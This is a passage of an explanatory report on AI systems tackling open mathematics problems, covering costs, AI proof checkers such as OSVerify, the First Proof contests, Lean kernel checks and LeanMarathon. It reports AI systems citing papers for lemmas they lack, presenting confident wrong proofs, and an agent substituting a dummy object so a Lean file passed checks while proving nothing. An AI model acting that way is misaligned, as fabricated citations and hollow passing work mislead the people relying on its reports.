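Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of their Erdős results at a few hundred dollars per problem, which they say excludes the cost of searching through the problems that went unsolved. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine successes. The real figure was probably higher, since the failed attempts ran until the system gave up.

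None of these sums includes the time of the people who wrote the Lean statements, checked them or read the proofs.

Spending more per conjecture settles more of them, but the returns diminish quickly. On OEIS Open, the share of conjectures settled rose by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending per conjecture. At that rate, Opus 4.8 would have settled about 98 of the 492 conjectures with a limit of $5 per conjecture instead of $50, at a total cost of at most $2,460, or about $25 per success. Raising the limit to $50 would then add 49 successes and at least $15,500 in costs, or more than $300 per additional success.

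This is a rough estimate, because Adamczewski told the agents their budgets and they might have worked differently with smaller ones. Still, it suggests trying every problem on a long list of neglected ones cheaply before spending much on any one. The curves showed no clear sign of levelling off at $200, so larger budgets would probably settle more than 44%, but at a steeply rising cost.

Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on the harder Erdős problems, or about $44,000 for each of the five that Astra solved. Besides the first two and problem 1, Astra proved problems 548 and 571, each in one of three attempts. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, between two and five at each, and solved none. So the 3% does not apply equally to every problem on the list. At these budgets, Astra could solve a couple of the problems every time and a few more some of the time.

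## Can AI systems check each other's proofs?

Few people can read a given informal research proof well enough to judge it. Most AI drafts on open problems are wrong, so developers have another language model read them first.

In the simplest arrangement, this AI checker receives the problem and the proof, looks for errors, and answers "pass" or "reject". It usually runs in a new session without the drafting history, as in Liam Price's method and in Aletheia. In Danus, an open-source system that Liu helped to build, several agents work on different parts of a proof, and a new copy of the model, with no memory of earlier work, checks each statement they submit. The software allows only the checker to mark a statement as proved. On one problem about matroids, the checker accepted 3,157 statements in about five days, and the final proof needed 499 of them. If an accepted statement turns out to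 be wrong, Danus can remove it along with everything that depends on it.

Most systems, like Aletheia, then repair a rejected draft and check it again. This rescues proofs with small faults, but it gives wrong proofs many chances to pass. Suppose a checker passes one wrong draft in ten and the problem is beyond the model's ability. After 20 wrong drafts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This calculation assumes the drafts are independent, which they aren't, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, a loop that stops at the first approval tends to stop on an error its checker can't detect. Liu warns that when a system produces lemmas in bulk, a weak checker lets false ones pile up "like a denial-of-service attack".

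Voting is another way to use extra checks. The same model judges a proof several times, and the proof fails if the share of rejections reaches some threshold. *pverify*, the code for a method called pessimistic verification, rejects a proof if any check reports an error. This catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs. If each check wrongly rejects one correct proof in ten, five independent checks will reject 41% of correct proofs.

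The votes can also come from different models, though someone has to check that each vote reflects an actual review of the proof. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a wrong proof that a panel of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to reject unanimously. The Google and OpenAI models had found fault with the mathematics, but the request to Anthropic's model had failed with a software error, which the system recorded as a rejection.

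### What a second check adds

One good checker isn't enough. Suppose an AI system writes 2,000 draft proofs, of which 5% are right, and a checker passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The checker would then pass 90 right proofs and 190 wrong ones.

| | Right proofs | Wrong proofs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Passed by one checker | 90 | 190 | 32% |
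| Passed by two independent checkers | 81 | 19 | 81% |
| Passed by two checkers that make the same mistakes | 90 | 190 | 32% |

The checker is right nine times out of ten, yet two thirds of the proofs it passes are wrong, because it was given many more wrong drafts than correct ones. A second checker with the same error rates raises the share of correct proofs to 81% if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but adds nothing if it makes exactly the same mistakes. Most real cases probably fall in between. If the second checker passes half of the 190 wrong proofs that the first one passed, and still passes 90% of the correct ones, the share rises only to 46%.

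For the people who read what is left, the useful figure is the number of proofs they must read to find one right one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for it:

1 + (1 − *p*)*w* / (*pr*)

Here *p* is the share of drafts that are right, *w* is the share of wrong drafts that pass, and *r* is the share of right drafts that pass. In the example, an expert without a checker reads 20 drafts for each right one. One checker reduces this to 3.1. Two independent checkers reduce it to 1.2, but together they reject 19 of the 100 right proofs.

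One checker's result in the example is close to a real result from Aletheia, where 31.5% of the 200 answers that mathematicians marked were technically correct. This figure doesn't show whether Aletheia's verifier has the error rates in the example, because nobody graded the output it rejected. That output could have contained no right answers, or it could have contained 63, in which case the verifier rejected half of all the right answers it saw. The graders would have found 31.5% correct in either case.

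The most important unknown in this calculation is how often AI checkers make the same mistakes, which has rarely been measured directly. Nie and colleagues found a strong hint when they asked one model to judge each proof up to 64 times. More votes caught more wrong proofs at first, but the gains levelled off. Extra votes only give a better estimate of how often that model rejects a given proof, so they don't help with an error it misses nearly every time.

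### OSVerify: proposing errors, then confirming them

Nie and colleagues built a checker called OSVerify to overcome this limit. It uses separate agents to find errors and to confirm them, based on the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding one.

The first agent, the proposer, looks for as many possible errors as it can. It examines the whole solution, then splits it in two at a suitable place and splits each half again, so it examines up to seven pieces, including the whole. It is always given the full problem and solution, because a step can look wrong out of context. For each suspected error, it explains why the error might invalidate the proof.

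Many of these suspicions are groundless. The second agent, the validator, therefore takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. In the tests, it did this 16 times per error. A solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any of its proposed errors received, because a single serious error invalidates the proof. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a set threshold.

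The researchers first tested the idea behind the design on proofs of research problems, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When the model judged whole solutions, its scores ranked a wrong one above a right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it judged individual proposed errors, the corresponding figure was 90%.

They then compared OSVerify with voting on three sets of solutions that people had already marked right or wrong. The problems in Putnam100 come from an undergraduate competition, those in Hard2Verify also come from competitions, and those in FirstProof-Eval come from mathematicians' own research. The researchers used weak models to imitate a situation where the problems are too hard for the checker to solve itself. The table gives the share of wrong solutions that each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones, with gpt-oss-120b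 as the checker.

| Test set | Wrong and right solutions | One check | 16 votes | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 and 50 | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 and 37 | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 and 35 | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

A zero means a single check rejected too many correct solutions, so it could stay within the limit only by passing everything. For the last column, the researchers trained the validator on examples of fatal and harmless errors. With another weak model, gpt-5-mini, OSVerify's lead over voting was 17 points on the research proofs but only three on Hard2Verify. OSVerify uses more computation per solution than 16 votes do, but on FirstProof-Eval it also beat voting when both used the same amount.

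The 5% limit on wrongful rejections is less reliable than it looks. With 35 correct solutions, it allows only one wrongful rejection, since two would be 5.7%. The researchers also set the threshold using the same solutions on which they reported results, whereas someone checking new proofs has to set it beforehand.

Even with these favourable thresholds, experts still have a lot to read. If 5% of drafts are right, the FirstProof-Eval figures mean that an expert reads 13.8 proofs for each right one after voting, and 9.4 after OSVerify. The OSVerify figure is about half of the 20 they would read with no checker, but three times the figure for the imaginary checker in the example. Stronger models would presumably do better, but Nie and colleagues didn't run this comparison with them because such models might be able to solve the test problems outright.

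### Errors that other checkers missed

The researchers also ran OSVerify with stronger models on manuscripts that nobody had sorted in advance. One was a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. The conjecture is that a certain whole number attached to an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic curve central to number theory, is always 1 for a suitable choice of curve. According to *On The Manin Constant* (2026), ChatGPT-6 Pro produced the first proof in October, after persistent prompting by Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory.

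The other contributors and several AI systems then checked drafts of the paper. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed an early draft in 12 separate rounds and found no errors. OSVerify found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. OSVerify was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than some of the models that missed the error, so a stronger model can't explain why OSVerify found it.

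Twelve misses in a row are hard to explain as bad luck. If each round had an independent one-in-two chance of catching the error, all 12 would miss it once in 4,096 cases. More likely, such models nearly always overlook this error when they read a paper in the ordinary way. This is a single case, though, and people remember it because the other checks failed.

Liu describes a similar sequence for a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

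The researchers also ran OSVerify on 11 preprints from OpenAI's large release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, each of which was supposed to settle a central problem in its field. In each one, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts then confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

That result is impressive for finding mistakes to fix, but less reassuring for sorting papers into right and wrong. A filter that rejected a paper for any of these mistakes would have discarded 11 papers whose main results held up. Because all 11 contained mistakes, the result also doesn't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms about papers without mistakes.

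OSVerify also checks proofs inside Rethlas, the agent that answered Anderson's question about rings. Together they proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects several parts of number theory and geometry. OSVerify accepted the final proofs, and experts agreed that they were correct.

These cases come from people with a stake in the tool. Liu co-wrote the papers on both OSVerify and the Manin constant. The errors were real, but nobody outside the team chose the manuscripts or counted the ones where OSVerify missed an error.

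### First Proof

A more independent test needs problems with unpublished answers and readers with no stake in the outcome. In *First Proof* (February 2026), eleven mathematicians set ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them. They posted the answers in encrypted form and gave anyone about a week to try the questions.

The organisers' own trials showed that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its proof is correct. *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the AI models they tried produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but that only two were correct.

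OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the questions and had more success. When the answers came out on 14 February, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at "at least five". After reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis, the company had come to believe that its proof for problem 2 was wrong.

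At least one of the six proofs OpenAI had believed were correct was wrong, although the company had selected among attempts, consulted experts, and used ChatGPT to help check them. An error rate of one in six is modest for a hurried week, but mathematicians would not want to build on results that fail that often. The count of five isn't final, because the organisers didn't formally grade this round and several other proofs were still under review. Google DeepMind also entered Aletheia, and a majority of the assessors accepted its proofs for six problems.

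Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organisers, explains in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* why the answers were so hard to judge. The errors made one think, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" An expert reading a colleague's proof can usually take fluent use of the vocabulary as a sign that the basics are right, but could not do so with these proofs.

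For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees, who didn't know which system had written which proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by university teams. At least two referees read each of the 39 solutions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it needed minor revisions at most.

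Two of the failures look like a case of shared mistakes. Problem 3 is to find the values of *p* for which a weighted average of coin tosses, each landing heads with probability *p*, is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof on two lemmas, a comparison with the unweighted case and an estimate for that case, and attributed both to papers that don't contain them. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which runs on the same model with extra software, based its proof on a very similar pair of lemmas, again with references that didn't support them. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA system's comparison lemma. The extra software raised the cost from $16 to $637 without removing the mistake.

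The university systems did try to check citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues saw many failures. In the most blatant, ChatGPT, working alone on problem 4, in geometry, quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to what it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem, and deduced the answer in a few lines. That paper contains no such theorem. A checker that tests only whether each step follows from the one before would find no error in the deduction.

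The error in problem 5, which concerns a randomly disturbed heat equation, involved much less text. ChatGPT cited a real result as if it held everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere, which means it can fail on a set of total size zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error.

These reports are now also used to test AI checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of the refereed solutions, 13 flawed and three correct, and also has the checker confirm that each proof addresses the assigned problem. With only three correct proofs, a single wrongful rejection gives a false-rejection rate of one third. There are still too few expert-graded research-level proofs to measure a good checker's error rates with any precision.

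### When a wrong answer costs points

In the second round, a system lost nothing by submitting a wrong proof. The third round, in October 2026, gave incorrect solutions negative scores, while a blank page scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the score then reflects the work of reading a bad proof. This scoring also rewards a system that can tell when its own answer is wrong.

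First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, built by a university team, had answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra alone had answered seven. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models ProofCouncil uses, which are Astra and models from Anthropic and Google. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, about 52 times as much as Astra's $36. The two extra solutions may be partly due to models from different companies checking each other, but ProofCouncil also spends more on finding proofs, and the scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

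Anthropic's entry, Siege, made the most visible use of the option to decline problems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), it submitted answers to five problems and declined the other five, all of which other systems solved. Declining these spared the referees some reading, but only three of the five submitted answers were correct.

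### A filter, or a replacement for the expert?

Nie and colleagues regard AI checkers as a filter that should spare human experts from reading wrong proofs while rejecting as few correct ones as possible. They think experts remain essential for establishing that a result is valid. Even a quite imperfect filter can be useful. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper and uses less than a tenth of a weekly subscription allowance, which costs little compared with a specialist's time.

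Human readers also miss errors, which is one argument for giving AI checkers a larger role. OSVerify found a mistake in the early draft on the Manin constant that human readers had missed, and it has also found mistakes in papers published in leading journals. In *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026), a mathematician reports that ChatGPT found a gap in one of their own proofs and suggested the repair. If AI checkers keep improving, an expert's reading may eventually add very little to theirs.

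The evidence doesn't yet support replacing expert readers with AI checkers. When an AI checker finds errors that people missed, that is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't show that the checker would find the errors people catch. A replacement would have to be wrong very rarely about the proofs it passes, on research problems that its developers didn't choose. The most encouraging evidence of this kind is still the QED project's 17 accepted proofs, which are too few to settle the matter. The second round of First Proof showed that a false lemma can survive hundreds of dollars' worth of extra computation when the same model does most of the work.

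For now, some mathematicians use AI checkers heavily but still read everything themselves. *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026) began as a proof by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the proof, repeated the computations independently and drafted the paper. The human author then went through the draft line by line and rewrote most of it. The author also has AI-written proofs that appear to settle the next four cases. He or she plans to combine three of them with the first proof in a paper of about 120 pages, but only after understanding and verifying them in full.

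## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

An expert or an AI checker can overlook a false step in an informal proof. Lean checks every step mechanically and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. This gives a stronger guarantee than either kind of reader can, but it covers only one formal statement. It also depends on the definitions behind that statement, a few axioms, and the checking software.

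### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every expression has a type. The number 5 has the type "natural number", and a function's type specifies what it takes in and what it returns. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Lean checks a proof by confirming that the expression has that type.

The Zulip Chat Archive, which preserves discussions among Lean users, has a good small example from January 2026. The theorem is the rule that if *P* is true and *P* implies *Q*, then *Q* is true. Here it is with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof:

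```
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry
```

The statement runs from `∀`, which means "for all", to the last `Q`. The complete version replaces `sorry` with a term:

```
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q :=
  fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp
```

The term is a function with four inputs. The two underscores stand for *P* and *Q*, `hp` is a proof of *P*, and `hpq` is a proof that *P* implies *Q*. In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function, so `hpq` turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. Applying it to `hp` gives a proof of *Q*, as the theorem requires. Lean would reject the reverse, `hp hpq`, because *P* could be any statement and a proof of it need not be a function.

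A program called the kernel makes this check. People and AI systems rarely write long terms directly. They write tactics, commands such as `omega` in the earlier example about even numbers, and Lean runs these to build the term. The kernel then checks the finished term. The official manual, The Lean Language Reference, points out that bugs in tactics therefore don't threaten the soundness of the system. For the same reason, the check doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the tactics.

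### Finding the gaps and assumptions

Lean gives a warning when a theorem contains `sorry`, but it still lets later theorems use the result. People can therefore prove the parts of a long argument out of order, but a theorem can also look finished while a lemma it relies on has no proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor still shows its usual check marks in this case.

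Internally, Lean treats a missing proof as an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof. One command lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas:

```
#print axioms mp
```

For the complete version of `mp`, Lean reports that the theorem does not depend on any axioms. For the version with `sorry`, it lists `sorryAx`. Most research proofs depend on some or all of three standard axioms:

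- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets a mathematician treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has at least one, even when there is no rule for choosing it.

Mathematicians use these principles routinely. Any other name on the list needs an explanation. It may be an extra axiom that the author added, in which case the theorem holds only if that axiom does. The name `Lean.trustCompiler` means that Lean ran part of the proof as an ordinary compiled program and the kernel accepted the result without checking it. This speeds up large calculations, but the proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well, and outside checkers cannot recheck that part.

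### What SafeVerify and Comparator add

An ordinary compile shows that a file proves the statements written in it, but not that these are the statements the user asked about. The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from proofs that might mislead the reader. It recommends stricter checks for the second group, in which it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. This seems sensible for an agent that runs until a checker accepts its file.

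The programs SafeVerify and Comparator each compare a submitted proof with a trusted file containing the original statement. Their descriptions in Reservoir, Lean's package index, list similar checks.

| Check | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| The theorem has the same name and statement as in the trusted file | The proof is of the statement the user set |
| The definitions used in the statement match | The terms in the statement keep their meaning |
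| The proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the standard three | The proof has no gaps or added assumptions |
| The kernel checks the submitted proof again from the start | The verdict does not rest on the session that produced the proof |

Comparator, which the organisation behind Lean developed for AI mathematics competitions, also builds the submission inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that protects the rest of the computer. It can run a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. When both kernels run, a user needs only one of them to be correct.

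Some problems leave a blank for the solver to fill in, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. Comparator can check that the entry has the right type, but a person or another program has to confirm that it answers the question and doesn't merely restate it.

In his tests on OEIS conjectures, Adamczewski used SafeVerify and ran the checks separately from the agent, so that the verdict wouldn't depend on the state of the agent's machine. Compiling a Lean file can run code in the file, and an agent can change files on the machine where it works. He therefore used three isolated environments, none with network access. The agent wrote its proof in the first. Only the text of the proof went to the second, which compiled it with a clean copy of Lean and Mathlib. The third compared the result with Adamczewski's own copy of the conjecture.

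As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran Comparator on all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions. SafeVerify had accepted 147 resolutions, and Comparator accepted 144. Comparator rejected five that SafeVerify had accepted, because the Lean versions of those conjectures had an unusual defect, and accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. None of these differences came from bad reasoning in the proofs. Comparator's count lowers the success rate from 30% to 29%, and Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions of the test.

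These tools also help people who disagree about a claimed solution. In another Zulip Chat Archive discussion, about proofs of unsolved problems, one contributor favoured publishing a statement file that works with Comparator and imports nothing beyond Mathlib. Everyone can then check the proof against the same statement, without searching a large project for a changed definition.

### What a user still has to trust

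All these checks rely on the kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people found several bugs in it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a complete Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because the kernel lacked a check on one kind of definition.

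In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes the developers' account of what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers produced a fix within an hour. They describe the bug as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. Code written in the ordinary way could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean made the missing check. The bug is therefore unlikely to have affected proofs by people or AI systems that were simply trying to prove a theorem.

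The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug affected Comparator. The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which contained an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The current version rejected the disproof.

AI systems helped find some of the other bugs. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, though the bug did not affect Comparator. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that nanoda rejected the false proofs based on Selsam's bug but accepted one based on a different bug.

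As with AI checkers, a second kernel helps most when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its developer had copied that part of the design. But Carneiro (2026) reports in *Lean4Lean* a proof that parts of the kernel are correct, and work on that proof uncovered a soundness bug that is no longer present.

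Developers have also written many new checkers. In late November, the Lean Kernel Arena compared 36 checkers, including variants of the same program, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and ten other checkers judged all 247 correctly. They could still make errors that the tests don't cover. But a second check takes little processor time. The official kernel can recheck all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes of it, and the fastest checker in about one minute.

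Checking a proof with several kernels still requires trusting the logic they all implement and, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out, the compiler or interpreter of the language each kernel is written in. A user of Comparator also has to trust its code and sandbox. For ordinary mathematical work, these risks seem small compared with the risk of a wrong statement or definition in the trusted file, which no kernel can detect.

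### Formalizing whole papers with LeanMarathon

Formalizing a research paper in Lean may take hundreds of lemmas, and one badly stated lemma can waste the work on everything that depends on it. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to contain such mistakes. It keeps the project in one Lean file, called the blueprint, which pairs each lemma's formal statement with a version in ordinary mathematical language.

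One agent writes the blueprint from the paper, with `sorry` in place of every proof. A second agent compares the main theorems with a list of targets that people supplied. Other agents then prove the lemmas in parallel, starting with those that don't depend on unproved ones. Each agent can edit only its own part of the file and cannot change the formal statement it is proving. If an agent finds its statement false or unsuitable, it reports the problem, and a repair agent compares the blueprint with the paper. A fixed program accepts or rejects each change, so no agent approves its own work.

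The researchers tested LeanMarathon on two papers that had used AI. One, by Barreto, Kang and colleagues, generalizes Aletheia's solution to problem 1051. The other concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another. LeanMarathon, running on GPT-5.5, formalized all seven target theorems without `sorry` or added axioms.

| Erdős problems | Target theorems | Lemmas and theorems proved | Approximate cost |
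|---|---|---|---|
| 1051 and its generalizations | 4 | 111 | $257 |
| 1196 | 1 | 44 | $189 |
| 164 and 1217 | 2 | 103 | $624 |

In total, it proved 258 lemmas and theorems for about $1,070. The last run started from the finished file for problem 1196 and reused all of it. Other people had already formalized problems 164 and 1196 with AI tools, but nobody had formalized problem 1217 or the generalizations of 1051.

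Aristotle, which formalized the solution to problem 728, failed on both papers when Zhang and colleagues gave it the same material. On the paper about problem 1051, it worked for 40 hours and produced 751 lines, with `sorry` in place of the two hardest parts, which were an estimate for the tail of a series and a construction of sequences whose sums are rational. On problem 1196, it ran for 24 hours and returned a 24-line file whose only theorem had no proof. It could not show that the Dirichlet eta function always increases. This comparison covers one other product and two papers that LeanMarathon's developers chose, so it is weak evidence of how the systems would compare elsewhere.

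An earlier version of LeanMarathon had also failed on the paper about problem 1051. After about twelve days, its file had grown to 12,910 lines, with 26 uses of `sorry` and none of the target theorems proved. In that version, the repair agent had no access to the paper. When the proof of a lemma stalled, the agent invented machinery that wasn't in the paper, and the project moved further from the intended proof. Lean could check whether the new lemmas were valid, but not whether they helped prove the target theorems.

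Lean's definitions also caused trouble. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to any infinite sum that doesn't converge in the required sense. An early Lean version of problem 1196 put an upper bound on a sum without requiring it to converge, so the bound held even for a divergent series. The system then added the missing condition. A mathematician reading the paper would have assumed convergence.

### Where Mathlib runs out

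Problem 1196 also needed mathematics that Mathlib lacked. To show that the eta function increases, LeanMarathon had to prove several facts about probability distributions that the paper covered in one sentence. This took five rounds of repairs, each adding a more basic lemma, but the missing material was small enough for the agents to supply.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use LeanMarathon to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which relies on deep algebraic number theory. Mathlib has almost none of the theory needed, and LeanMarathon's rules forbid adding it as axioms. The agent writing the blueprint replaced the proof's number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the fractions, with a dummy object and placeholder values. The file compiled and passed the automatic checks, but it proved nothing about actual number fields. The run later stalled because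 the geometric steps needed properties that the dummy object didn't have.

If a formal proof needs a theorem that Mathlib lacks, it can include a proof of that theorem, but this may take far more work than the new result, as it did for the unit distance disproof. The formal proof can also assume the theorem, which makes the result conditional. This may be reasonable if the theorem is well established, the formal proof states it exactly, and readers can see that it is assumed.

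A missing definition is a more basic problem, because without it Lean can't express the statement directly. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, gives the example of a stationary integral varifold, a generalized kind of surface. Lean has no definition for it, so whoever writes the Lean file has to translate the claim into terms that Lean does have, and the guarantee then depends on that translation.

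### A certificate does not check the printed proof

Mathematicians often call a complete Lean proof a certificate. It certifies the proof in the Lean file, which may differ from the proof in an accompanying paper. For example, Aristotle's certificate for problem 728 was valid even though GPT-5.2 Pro's original argument contained minor errors.

LeanMarathon found a more serious gap in the paper by Barreto, Kang and colleagues. Their proof requires every term *a*ₙ in one stretch of a sequence to be at least *e*ⁿ. They pick a position *R* where the next term is large, then find the last position *P* before *R* where the term is too small. They assume that every term from *P* + 1 to *R* + 1 is large enough, but nothing in their argument prevents the term at *R* from being too small.

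An agent reported the unjustified step, and the repair agent changed an earlier lemma to allow for this case. The theorem is therefore correct, but its Lean proof differs slightly from the paper's argument. Someone who knew only that the theorem had a certificate could easily assume that the printed proof was sound too.

More often, the printed proof is correct but leaves out many steps. The paper's proof for problem 1217 takes about 62 lines, whereas the Lean version has roughly 84 lemmas and definitions. The Lean version uses about 14 lemmas for what the paper calls "a routine calculation". Readers with the right background may be able to fill in such steps, but the certificate doesn't show them how the author meant to fill them in.

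In August 2026, OpenAI published manuscripts together with Lean certificates. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The public files list no uses of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in the main results. Lean checked the formal version of each argument but not the manuscript.

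Later that month, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki mistakenly reported that a condition in one of the printed proofs was reversed. The proof is about quantum games, in which two players try to win many rounds at once, and the condition concerns the probability of losing a round. The manuscript marks a loss with a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so they read the condition as being about the probability of winning. They withdrew the objection in a revision dated 25 August. The printed condition was correct, and their report gave no reason to doubt the certificate.

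Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) recount this mistake in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* and survey 18 assessments of the ten chapters, including their own. They found no confirmed error in any main result, though the assessments vary in depth and some cover only part of a proof.

The most doubt remains about the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The conjecture gives the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates in its interior. Two assessments found no error in the proof, but one recommended a major revision because several passages were too compressed to check independently. The certificate is strong evidence for the formal theorem, but it doesn't supply the explanations missing from the manuscript.

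One way to connect a written proof to its Lean version is to match the lemmas to the Lean file, as Sothanaphan did for problem 728. A reader who doubts a step can then look up its formal counterpart. This was manageable for a proof of a few pages, but it would be a large project for the 8,513 lines that LeanMarathon wrote about problem 1051 and its generalizations.

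## Was the right problem solved?

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but that statement may lack a condition, or a word in it may not mean what the problem's author intended. Neglected problems are especially prone to such faults, because few people have read them closely enough to notice. Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, concerns a problem that AI had just solved after it had been open for roughly 30 years. In it, Thomas Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the problem in that time. He said he hadn't either, and had just written it on his site and moved on.

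The way Erdős posed problems adds to the risk of solving the wrong one. In *Some of My Favourite Problems in Number Theory, Combinatorics, and Geometry* (1995), he admitted that he could not avoid repetition across his many papers on unsolved problems. His wording sometimes varied from one paper to the next. Some versions were also ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine credits Bloom with working out the most sensible reading of each.

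### Where a fault can enter

Sometimes Erdős wrote the wrong thing, as he did with problem 75. In other cases, somebody changed a word when copying the problem. Problem 128 is about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices), some joined by lines (edges). It asks whether a graph with *n* vertices must contain a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least half the vertices has more than *n*²/50 edges. An induced subgraph keeps every edge between the chosen vertices. Erdős wrote "induced subgraph" in 1993, but Bloom's site said only "subgraph". An ordinary subgraph can leave edges out, so there is always one with no edges. This meant no graph could meet the condition, which made the claim trivially true.

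A correct wording can also depend on a convention that the solver doesn't know. Finally, the translation into Lean can go wrong, which produces a misformalization, a formal statement that does not say what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of a definition meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + 3*x*. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its degree are 0. Because 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true. The second line below is the correction:

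```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The collection's maintainers call any unfaithful Lean statement a "misformalization", even if the fault was already in the source. They have corrected 291 misformalizations.

| Origin of the fault | What went wrong | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Lean read the syntax differently, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
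| Translation into Lean | Lean's types or operations behaved unexpectedly | 103 |
| Translation into Lean | The translator misstated the problem, for example by dropping a condition | 140 |
| Unstated convention | The source left out something experts take for granted | 23 |
| Source | The statement changed as people repeated it | 15 |
| Source | The source contained a mathematical mistake | 1 |

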